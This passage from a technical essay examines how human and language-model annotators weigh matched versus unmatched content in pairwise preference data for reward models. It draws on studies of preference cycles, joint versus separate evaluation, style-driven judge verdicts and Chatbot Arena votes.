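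Halpern and colleagues also note that many developers replace split votes with the majority choice before training. In the ibuprofen example, this replacement turns a 56% preference for A into a unanimous one and hides that annotators were almost evenly divided.

### Uneven attention and the cycle condition

Annotators may miss the value of a warning for reasons other than alignability, such as the effort of checking a medical claim. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyses limited attention in general. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with the penalty weight β, Xing's equation for the log-odds of a choice is

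$$\ell=d+m\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the considered difference between the responses. The attention multiplier *m*, which cannot be negative, determines how much of that difference gets through to the choice. The default *d* is a pull toward one response that attention doesn't scale, such as a liking for a familiar format or for whichever response comes first.

Xing motivates the equation with rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it seems worth the cost, but doesn't fully derive the equation from the theory. In that theory, *m* is one divided by the cost of information, so differences that are costly to check have a low multiplier.

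Suppose one answer is better by 1.5. With *m* = 1 and no default, annotators choose it 82% of the time, but with *m* = 0.1 they choose it only 54% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 54% is evidence that the answers are almost equally good. Xing distinguishes comparisons like this one, which are hard because the difference is hidden, from those that are hard because the answers really are close.

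Alignability is one possible source of uneven attention. In the two-weight model, a pair that differs only in clarity has a multiplier of 1, and a pair that differs only in a warning has a multiplier of 0.5. A multiplier alone can't describe the ibuprofen pair, though, because it can shrink the considered difference but never reverse it. The default has to do that, as rearranging the two-weight formula shows:

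$$aD_{\mathrm{al}}+nD_{\mathrm{non}}=n\,(D_{\mathrm{al}}+D_{\mathrm{non}})+(a-n)\,D_{\mathrm{al}}$$

The two-weight model is thus equivalent to using a constant multiplier of *n* and a default equal to the extra weight on alignable differences. For the ibuprofen pair, the considered difference contributes −0.25 and the default contributes +0.5.

Xing then asks when a single score per response can reproduce a set of log-odds. This is possible if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of compared responses. If such scores exist, going from A to B to C and back to A adds each score once and subtracts it once, so the total is zero. Conversely, if every cycle adds up to zero, an analyst can fix one response's score and find any other by adding log-odds along a path of comparisons, and every path gives the same score.

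The three responses in the table fail this test, since 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Constant attention without defaults passes because it only rescales the true scores, but uneven attention usually fails. Defaults pass if they amount to a fixed bonus for each response, as the extra weight on clarity does when every answer has some degree of clarity.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a more capable reward model doesn't remove this difficulty. In its example, response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish two of the responses must give them the same score, so it predicts an even split for a pair that splits two to one. If the model can distinguish all three, still no scores fit all three pairs, because the log-odds around the cycle add up to about 2.08, while score differences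 must add up to zero.

Dong and colleagues prove that the avoidable part of the training loss divides into two parts, one from distinctions that the reward model cannot make and one from comparisons that no scores can reconcile. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot dialogues, richer representations reduced the first part but increased the second, and the total was often lowest with representations of intermediate size. A reward model that detects every warning might therefore fit some datasets worse than a cruder one.

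Cycles in pooled data can come from people who are each consistent but disagree with one another, as could those in Kivetz and Simonson's group results. Dong and colleagues analyse this case. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsidered Tversky's 1969 data and more than 20 other studies and found no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences in individuals. The product experiments are somewhat better evidence, because their cycles ran in the direction that the shared attributes predicted. An analyst studying a dataset of responses would likewise need to show that the cycles follow from what each pair shares.

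### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

When no scores fit, developers still train the reward model, and the resulting scores are a compromise. Xing gives an example in which that compromise is wrong even though, for every pair, most annotators choose the better response. Three responses A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and ε is a small positive number.

| Pair | Considered difference | Attention multiplier | Observed log-odds |
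|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε |

For small log-odds, the Bradley–Terry fit is approximately a least-squares fit. If the three pairs are equally common, each response's score leads over the other two must add up to the same total as its observed log-odds. Setting C's score to zero gives

$$(r_A-r_B)+r_A=2\varepsilon,\qquad (r_B-r_A)+r_B=4\varepsilon$$

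The solution is *r<sub>A</sub>* = 8ε/3 and *r<sub>B</sub>* = 10ε/3, so B ranks above A, as the Borda result implies. With ε = 0.4, A beats B and C 60% of the time each. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C 88% of the time, for an average of 64%. B's average is higher because annotators can easily see its advantage over C.

The reversal disappears once ε exceeds about 0.63, because A's two win rates keep rising with ε while B's win rate over C is already close to 100%. So this failure occurs only when choices are fairly noisy, as they often are in preference data.

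Xing's example also requires attention to be ten times greater for one pair than for another. Weights of 1 for alignable differences and 0.5 for nonalignable ones produce only a twofold difference, but that can still reverse a ranking when the values are less evenly spaced. Suppose B and C contain the same kind of material, worth 0.8 in B and nothing in C, while A contains entirely different material worth 1. The difference between B and C is alignable, so its log-odds are 0.8. A's differences from B and C are nonalignable, so their log-odds are half the differences in value, or 0.1 and 0.5. A's log-odds add up to 0.6 and B's to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so B gets the higher score even though A is worth more. With these weights, B outscores A in this arrangement whenever B's considered lead over C is more than three times A's lead over B (again assuming small log-odds).

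### Why labels alone can't settle the question

Many explanations could account for annotators choosing ibuprofen answer A 56% of the time. Each row below gives log-odds of 0.25 in Xing's equation.

| Explanation | Considered difference (A minus B) | Multiplier | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better and annotators see it | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better but this is hard to see | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
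| The answers are equal and A has the more familiar format | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B is better and the clearer layout gets extra weight | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Xing proves that the same ambiguity exists in any set of comparisons. For any scores and multipliers an analyst assumes, some set of defaults will reproduce the observed choice rates. Ruling out defaults helps only partly, because the multipliers can still fit any scores that rank each compared pair in the order the majority chose. A larger neural network or dataset would not remove the ambiguity. A prior assumption about the scores might select one explanation, but the labels would provide no evidence for it over the others.

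Even when the analyst knows the multiplier and there is no default, low attention makes labels much less informative. To tell a considered difference of +δ from one of −δ with an error rate of at most α, the number of labels *N* must satisfy

$$N\ge\frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{m^2\delta^2}$$

For a difference of 0.5 and a 5% error rate, this requires at least 13 labels with full attention, 52 with a multiplier of 0.5, and 1,296 with a multiplier of 0.1. An unknown default could make any number of labels insufficient.

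Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no scores fit the data, training finds the scores whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears. They tested this on synthetic data by increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The scores moved steadily toward the closest fit, but the average error in the predicted choice rates fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. On data that scores could fit, the error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

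Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry model is appropriate if the chosen and rejected responses to a given prompt are drawn independently. They suspect that it may not fit pairs in which someone made the better response by editing the worse one. Adding a warning to an existing answer produces such a pair, with the warning as a nonalignable difference. The model may still fit these pairs if their choice rates happen to be consistent with a set of scores.

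### Information that could resolve the ambiguity

An analyst who knew which features people used in each comparison could recover more. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) assumes that people judge each pair on the few features that stand out, although their true ranking depends on all features. If only shared attributes stood out, this model would be the two-weight model with *n* = 0.

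Bower and Balzano illustrate the idea with a survey on how compact legislative districts look. People chose district A over B every time and B over C 67% of the time, but chose A over C only 70% of the time. If each choice depended on a single score per district, people would have chosen A over C at least as often as A over B. Bower and Balzano suggest that one feature, how far the outline departs from a convex shape, stood out when people compared A with either of the others. B and C looked alike in many respects, so people had to consider all the features.

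They prove that an analyst who knows which features people used in each pair can recover the true weights, provided the comparisons together cover every feature in enough combinations. The first condition is the harder one to meet. Their rule assumes that people use the features on which two items differ most. For the ibuprofen answers, that would be the warning, which is worth 1.5 in one answer and nothing in the other. The alignability hypothesis predicts that people rely on clarity instead, so an analyst who picked the wrong rule would correct the data in the wrong direction.

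If someone marked which attributes the responses in each pair shared, an analyst could estimate an attribute's weight separately for pairs where both responses have it and pairs where only one does, as Slovic and MacPhillamy did with student scores. If the weight were half as large when only one response has the attribute, that would suggest doubling those differences. This correction works only if the difference between no warning and a weak one is on the same scale as the difference between a weak warning and a strong one. Pairs in which both responses contain warnings provide evidence about the quality of warnings, but not about the value of having one.

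A separate model can also judge which labels are biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, multiply the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when a language model judges that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. They trained on questions designed to provoke known biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The resulting language models preferred the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the standard way.

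This could reverse the error in the ibuprofen pair. If choices of A get a factor of 0.5 and choices of B a factor of 1, the fitted gap changes from +0.25 to about −0.55, which is coincidentally close to the considered difference of −0.5. The correction depends on a detector that can already identify when clarity is getting too much weight. For the larger of their two datasets, Horter and colleagues calibrated their detector with 20 annotated examples of each bias. A detector for alignability would need similar examples.

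*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) replaces the single score with a Bradley–Terry score plus a component for cyclic preferences. This combination could reproduce all three choice rates in the cycle of A, B and C, which makes it a better description of what annotators choose. It would not restore the value of the warning in the simple dataset, because one score per response already fits that dataset perfectly, leaving no error for the cyclic component to correct.

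## Experiments that compare pairwise judgments with separate ratings

If people give unmatched content less weight when they compare responses side by side, their preference between two responses should sometimes reverse when they judge each one alone. Psychologists call these two situations joint and separate evaluation. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews many such reversals but attributes them to something other than alignability.

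### Two music dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors shopping for a used music dictionary, with between $10 and $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and others saw only one, and all of them said how much they would pay. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, gives the average prices:

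| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |

The $4 gap between students who saw only one dictionary could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the two formats is highly significant.

Hsee's explanation is that a student who sees one dictionary knows that a torn cover is bad but doesn't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. A student who also sees a dictionary with 20,000 entries can tell that it isn't. Evaluability is how easily someone can judge a value without comparing it with anything. People can understand a value and still find it hard to evaluate. A traveller in an unfamiliar country knows what $50 is but may not know whether it is a good price for a hotel room.

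Evaluability depends on what the judge knows. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a college applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on her score on an unfamiliar exam. When students knew nothing about the range of scores, the average rating rose only from 5.13 for a score of 1,100 to 5.84 for a score of 1,400. When they knew that these were the worst and best scores, it rose from 3.04 to 8.30.

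Hsee's 1996 paper also shows that knowing an attribute's usual range can remove a reversal. Hsee asked 202 students to price two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. He also told some of them that most CD changers have between 0.002% and 0.012% distortion.

| | 5 discs, less distortion | 20 discs, more distortion |
|---|---|---|
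| Range unknown, side by side | $228 | $204 |
| Range unknown, alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range known, side by side | $222 | $186 |
| Range known, alone | $222 | $177 |

Students who knew the range preferred the cleaner sound in both formats. The products were the same throughout, so this result is better evidence for Hsee's explanation than the dictionary experiment, where he had to assume which attribute was hard to judge.

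### How evaluability differs from alignability

The two dictionaries differ only in attributes they share, the number of entries and the condition of the cover, so all the differences between them are alignable. Evaluability explains why side-by-side viewing adds more weight to one shared attribute than to another, whereas alignability concerns the weight of shared attributes relative to unique ones.

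When a shared attribute is hard to judge alone, the other option's value gives people a reference point. A unique feature has no such reference point because the other option lacks that feature. Both theories therefore predict that such an attribute will have more weight relative to a unique feature when people see the options together than when they see them separately.

Evaluability and alignability predict different results when the shared attribute is easy to judge alone. A reader can tell that ibuprofen answer A has a tidy list of doses without seeing the tangled sentence in answer B. Whether an answer includes a warning is arguably easy to judge too. Hsee and colleagues say this of many yes-or-no attributes, such as whether an accountant is certified, because people know both possible values. If the layout and the warning are both easy to judge, evaluability predicts that their relative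 weight will be about the same in both formats, while alignability predicts that the warning will lose weight when annotators see the answers side by side.

But comparison could also lead annotators to give the warning more weight. An annotator who sees answer A alone may never think of blood thinners, and so won't mark it down for leaving them out. Seeing the warning in answer B makes the omission obvious.

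Comparison can make people give more weight to content that only one option has. Hsee (1998) described a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces and a larger set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and 9 broken ones. People who saw only one set valued the smaller set more highly, but people who saw both preferred the larger one. The seven extra intact pieces have no counterparts in the smaller set, yet they counted for more when people compared the sets.

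Hsee and colleagues describe the difference as 31 intact pieces against 24, which makes it alignable. Jameson and colleagues treated the number of shapes the same way, and that approach has the same weakness here. A simpler explanation for preferring the larger set may be that it contains everything in the smaller one, so a buyer gives up nothing by choosing it. If answer B were an exact copy of answer A with a warning added, annotators would probably prefer B for the same reason. In the actual pair, they have to weigh the warning against a clearer layout.

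Neither format always comes closer to considered value. Hsee and colleagues think joint evaluation is usually better because it makes trade-offs explicit, but they note that people often use what they chose without the alternative beside it. A shopper might buy ugly loudspeakers because they sound slightly better than an attractive pair in the shop. At home, without the other pair for comparison, the shopper no longer notices the better sound but still has to look at the ugly loudspeakers.

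Hsee and Zhang (2004) use the term "distinction bias" to mean that people who compare two options overestimate how much the difference will matter when they experience only one. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, a page in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt, by Anvari and colleagues in 2021, with mixed results. In the part that replicated, people who compared the options overestimated how much happier they would be after selling 160 copies of a book instead of 80.

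Chatbot users usually read one answer, so annotators comparing two could similarly reward small improvements in phrasing that a user would never notice. Matched differences would then get too much weight even in pairs with no unmatched content.

### Ratings and choices of language-model responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is an early comparison of the two formats for language models. It used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small model. Thirteen crowd workers rated responses individually from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared them in pairs, choosing the better one or calling them equal. Four people judged each item, and the main analysis combines the answers of three.

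Bansal and colleagues then turned the ratings into choices by treating the higher-rated response as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. The table shows the percentage of all pairs with each combination of results.

| | Choice: tie | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: response 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: response 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

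The formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs and disagreed on 59.4%. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model that judged responses in the same two formats, but its tables give these figures the other way round.)

Most of the disagreement involves ties. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of those where both produced a winner.

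Frequent ties in the ratings are unsurprising because the human raters gave many responses a perfect 7, and someone who would give two responses a 7 may still prefer one of them. Rounding the averages may also have added ties. When Bansal and colleagues compared annotators with one another, they rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number. If they did the same here, responses with averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both have counted as 5.

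Much of the remaining disagreement between ratings and choices may be ordinary disagreement between people, since the two formats agreed about as well as people using the same format did. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the combined choices of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, agreement between ratings and choices is 63.1% (40.6% full agreement plus half of the 45.0% of cases where only one format gave a tie).

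These figures aren't strictly comparable because combined answers are less noisy than one person's. If the format made no difference, agreement between formats should therefore have been somewhat higher than 62.7%. The format may well have had an effect, but a much smaller one than one would infer from the 59.4% figure.

People sometimes change their judgments even when the format stays the same. In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants kept only 73.9% of the choices they had first marked as "much better".

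Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they rate responses separately than when they choose between two. According to their abstract, people rated denser responses higher and cared more about accuracy when choosing. But in one example from the paper, the choosers liked a response for its density and the raters marked it down for the same reason. The evidence is a few written explanations, too few to establish which pattern is more common.

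### Separating the viewing format from the scale

Asking for a choice instead of a rating changes both what Hsee and colleagues call the evaluation mode (whether people see the options together or separately) and the evaluation scale (the kind of answer they give). The main experiment by Bansal and colleagues changed both, and also used different people for the choices and the ratings. Two other comparisons come closer to changing one factor at a time.

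In an appendix, Bansal and colleagues kept the 1-to-7 scale but showed both responses together. These ratings implied a different order from the separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. This suggests that replacing ratings with choices wasn't the main source of disagreement. But it's unclear from the appendix how many of the 58% were ties, or whether people or a language model gave the new ratings.

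In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues showed annotators both responses for the ratings as well as the choice. The difference between the two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength and direction of the choice. When the ratings were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases, so a five-point scale can miss many preferences.

| Comparison | View of the responses | Type of answer | Result |
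|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, main experiment | Changes | Changes | 59.4% disagreement |
| Bansal and colleagues, appendix | Changes | Same | 58% disagreement |
| Wang and colleagues | Same | Changes | Correlation of 0.90 |

Seeing responses together may matter far more than the type of answer, as the table suggests, but other differences between the studies could also have contributed to the result. Wang and colleagues' annotators had just rated both responses when they made their choices, and few people would immediately contradict themselves. Their project also used a specialist data company and more careful filtering than the crowd-work experiment, so its labels were probably less noisy. A cleaner test would give the same kinds of annotators the same responses in all four combinations of view and scale.

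### The evaluation format can favour the training format

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the format affects which trained model is judged better. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices, and GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both sets of judgments. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B produced 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Annotators then judged the selected responses against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

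When people made pairwise judgments, ordinary Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time against DaVinci-003, counting ties as half a win. Responses selected by the ratings-trained reward model won 39.2% of the time, and those selected by the choice-trained model won 45.1%. The table shows the improvement over ordinary Alpaca responses in percentage points.

| Human evaluation | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
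|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judgments | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Separate ratings | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on the same format, but their results clearly support this only for pairwise evaluation, which favoured the model trained on pairwise choices. Separate ratings put the two models only 0.7 points apart. With 553 instructions, chance alone could move a win rate by about four points, so the ratings give no real reason to prefer either model.

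The pairwise result still matters for the hypothesis about alignability. Suppose a reward model has learned from pairwise judgments to undervalue warnings. If developers then test the language model with more pairwise judgments, the new annotators may undervalue warnings too. Missing warnings would then lower the result less than they should, and the test would show an improvement.

### Adding a style to one response

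In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) changed the responses as well as the format. They used four language models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges and no human annotators. For each pair of responses from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from several models, the researchers recorded which response a judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing response in a more confident, wordier or more flattering style, with instructions to leave its facts and errors unchanged, and the judge evaluated the pair again.

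| Style added to the losing response | Pairwise verdicts that flipped | Separate scores that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy | 35.2% | 9.25% |
| Flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The gap was similar for large and small judges. On average, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model flipped 32.3% of its pairwise verdicts, and the 3-billion-parameter model flipped 38.0%.

Fewer flips don't necessarily mean that style had less influence on the scores. Suppose a judge considers one response worth 5.0 and the other 4.8, and a confident style adds 0.4 to the weaker one. The pairwise verdict flips because 5.2 is higher than 5.0. If the judge gives only whole-number scores, both responses get a 5 before and after the change, so nothing flips even though style had the same influence.

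The judges' scores do seem to have been coarse. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues compared responses that followed all their formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. Separate scores tied for 85% to 93% of these pairs, depending on the judge, while pairwise verdicts tied for only 2% to 7%. A tie was correct because the researchers had told the judges to consider only whether responses followed the instructions. But a judge that gave every response the same score would also have done well on this test.

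A further test shows that the separate scores could reflect real differences in quality. The researchers paired a response that followed three formatting instructions with one that broke some of them, then made the worse response sound more confident. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when the worse response broke only one or two instructions, while separate scores remained about as accurate as before. This is fairly good evidence that style distracted these judges more in the pairwise format. The test doesn't show that separate scores would reflect subtler differences, such as whether a warning is specific enough to be useful.

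Of these experiments, this last test comes closest to testing alignability. Every response has some degree of confidence, so confidence is an alignable difference. Some of the instructions asked for particular elements, such as keywords or a bulleted list. If one response has the list and the other doesn't, the list is a nonalignable difference, like the bleeding warning. In some pairs, then, an alignable difference in confidence may have outweighed a nonalignable difference in content. However, the prompt told the judges exactly which elements to look for, and the researchers didn't separate missing elements from other mistakes, such as writing the wrong number of paragraphs.

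The result may not apply to people. Tripathi and colleagues say the models' preference for confident, wordy responses resembles biases found in people, but those earlier findings don't show that the pairwise format would make people four times as easy to sway. Language models process both responses in full, so unlike people, they can't miss a warning by skimming. But they may have learned some of their stylistic preferences from human preference data.

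### Newer judges and human annotators

Later work on language-model judges found similar disagreement between formats. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 650 questions with six answers each. In the easier set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the harder set, one model wrote all six, which is closer to how developers compare responses during training. The table gives results for two of the strongest judges at the time. Its last column shows how often a judge gave the same pairwise verdict after swapping the answers' order.

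| Judge | Scores and verdicts agree, easier set | Scores and verdicts agree, harder set | Verdict survives a swap, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% | 75.0% |

Unstable verdicts could account for much of GPT-5-Chat's disagreement on the harder set. They explain less of it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose verdicts were fairly stable but usually didn't match its scores. Tied scores are a likely reason, since six answers from the same model will often deserve about the same score.

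Feng and colleagues also found that judges became more consistent when they wrote one set of criteria for each question and used it for every pair of answers. They conclude that judges otherwise change their criteria depending on the pair. Alignability would cause such a change, but so would many other influences.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares repeated pairwise verdicts with scores from two smaller judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Their average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. The judges still picked winners, but often picked a different one when asked again, so some of the apparent sensitivity of pairwise judgments is noise.

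Recent human studies have mostly measured how stable people's judgments are, and none seems to have repeated the comparison between separate ratings and pairwise choices. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate-level annotators judge a sample of 50 questions from their two sets, showing each pair in both orders, to different people. The verdicts differed for 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. In a related timing study, annotators spent an average of 10.4 minutes on each harder pair, so haste is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

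Those human judgments may also contain preference cycles. Six answers make 15 pairs, or 30 verdicts when people judge each pair in both orders. On average, about 6.5 of the verdicts on a harder question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. Disagreement between the two orders accounts for at least 5 of those changes. The remaining 1.5 or so could reflect cycles or differences between the annotators.

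In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people compare unfamiliar texts and secretly swapped some of their choices. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, so it is doubtful that most of them had a firm preference to begin with. This is another reason to be wary of the explanations annotators give after choosing.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotations aren't stable preferences. In two existing datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistencies tended to go in particular directions, so they didn't average out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If many annotators have no settled view of a response, the question format can influence their answers more, but it is also hard to say which format is distorting their judgment.

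### Why alignability remains untested

These experiments show that asking for pairwise judgments instead of separate ratings affects how often responses tie and, at least for language-model judges, how much style matters. They don't show whether the effect depends on alignability, because each pair of responses probably contained both matched and unmatched differences, and nobody recorded which differences were matched. When ratings and choices favored different responses, the judge might have chosen the response with the better layout (a matched difference) or the one with an extra warning (an unmatched difference).

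Response length is a rough indication of whether annotators neglect or favour extra content. In the human pairwise data of Bansal and colleagues, chosen and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. A strong tendency either way might have produced a difference in length. But a response can be longer because it is repetitive, and 50 words leave little room for unmatched content.

Separate ratings aren't a neutral measure of what raters would value on reflection either. A rater who sees only answer A may overlook the missing warning, and one who sees only answer B may be too impressed by a mediocre warning. Raters also usually judge many responses in a row, and Hsee and colleagues note that people who see options one after another may compare each with those they remember, so evaluation is fully separate only when each person sees a single option.

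*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 18,750 separate ratings of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, with 25 people rating each response, as well as 12,500 pairwise preferences. Averaging the 25 ratings would remove much of the noise in the earlier comparison. With these data, someone could mark the matched and unmatched differences in each pair, then check whether responses whose main advantage is unmatched win fewer comparisons than their ratings predict. If they do, the reason might be that unmatched content is harder to judge, so the analyst would also need to measure how easily people can evaluate each feature alone.

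## Evidence in existing preference data

Researchers and companies have published hundreds of thousands of human choices between language-model responses. They didn't control whether the responses differed in alignable or nonalignable ways, so this evidence is only observational. It can still show whether the choices are consistent with giving each response a single score, and which features preferred responses tend to have.

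### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Xing analysed 57,477 of these contests among 64 models. If one score per model explained the votes, the log-odds of each model beating the next would sum to zero around every loop of compared models, apart from chance variation.

Xing left out ties, which made up 31% of the contests, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group contained 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing then found the scores that best fit the observed log-odds and measured what was left over. This cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, weighted by the number of votes.

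Noise alone would produce some cyclic part, because win rates based on a few hundred votes are inexact. Xing therefore simulated votes 2,000 times from the fitted scores and measured the cyclic part each time. It averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of simulations (p = 0.008).

So a single Bradley–Terry score per model nearly explains these votes. After a rough correction for noise, Xing estimates that the scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. For an evenly matched pair, that corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in the predicted win rate.

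The result remains significant when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). It weakens when each tie counts as half a win for both models (p = 0.06), and it is no longer significant when pairs with few votes are also included. Xing suggests that ties dilute the signal with uninformative votes. That may be right, but a tie is also a judgment, and the clearest result depends on excluding ties, which make up nearly a third of the votes.

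Pooling votes across topics can also create preference cycles. Suppose voters rank three models A > B > C on coding, B > C > A on recipes and C > A > B on translation, and each topic makes up a third of the prompts. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three topics, even though no voter has neglected any difference between the models. Pooling votes from people with different tastes can have the same effect, as Xing acknowledges.

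Xing also scores whole models, but whether a difference is alignable depends on the two responses being compared. One model may warn about drug interactions more often than another, but most prompts have nothing to do with drugs. Alignability could therefore strongly affect judgments of single pairs while barely changing the models' scores, and many other factors could cause a change that small.

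A failed fit also doesn't prove that majority preferences are cyclic. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 84% of the time. An actual rate of 75% would violate the model, but majorities would still rank A above B and B above C. In Xing's data, no cycle of three models is statistically significant after correcting for the number of cycles.

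*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) tests whether majority preferences form a consistent ranking. Most tests assume that they do unless the votes show otherwise, so a dataset with too few votes passes easily. Toyoda's test assumes that they don't unless the votes rule out a cycle in every group of three. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60% to 40%, the test needs roughly 105 votes per pair to accept this ranking at the 5% level. But it requires the same number of votes for every pair, and Xing's data cover only 74 of the 496 possible pairs.

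### Features that predict choices

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied which features winning responses tend to have in seven datasets, without choosing the features beforehand. They turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one response's numbers from the other's in each pair. A small neural network represented each difference using about four features out of 32, and a language model put the features into words. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

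The table gives some of their results in percentage points. HH-RLHF is an early public dataset from Anthropic, and PRISM contains conversations about values and controversial topics with participants born in 75 countries.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
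| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

People liked structured formatting in most of the datasets, but their reaction to confidence depended on the setting. The Reddit figures come from votes on individual comments, so they don't reflect choices between two responses seen side by side.

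Movva and colleagues think annotators disliked sustainability content because it was irrelevant to the prompts. The result doesn't show that people notice and punish unmatched content, because the feature covers both alignable and nonalignable differences. If one response recommends an eco-friendly hotel and the other a luxury hotel, the difference is alignable because both recommend a hotel. It would be nonalignable if one response added a paragraph on carbon emissions to an otherwise similar list.

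Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, so their results reveal little about factual errors. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,804 choices that clinicians made between answers to medical questions. Clinicians also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the choices than accuracy and harmlessness did, while refusals and advice to escalate a case explained almost none of them.

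Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness surface features, but this grouping mixes alignable and nonalignable differences. Clarity is usually an alignable difference, while an answer becomes less complete by leaving something out. Choices driven by clarity would fit the hypothesis, whereas a strong effect of completeness would count against it. An ibuprofen answer without the bleeding warning would probably score lower on completeness and perhaps on harmlessness too. The weak effect of escalation advice looks more like neglect, since such advice may well appear in only one answer. However, the researchers detected this advice with simple text rules, which could miss much of it.

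*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring omissions. The researchers used GPT-4o to break texts into single facts and calculate, for example, what share of a source's facts a summary included. They then counted the pairs in which people chose the response with more of some quality, subtracted the pairs in which people chose the other response, and divided by the total. A score of 1 means people always chose the response with more of the quality, and 0 means the quality made no difference.

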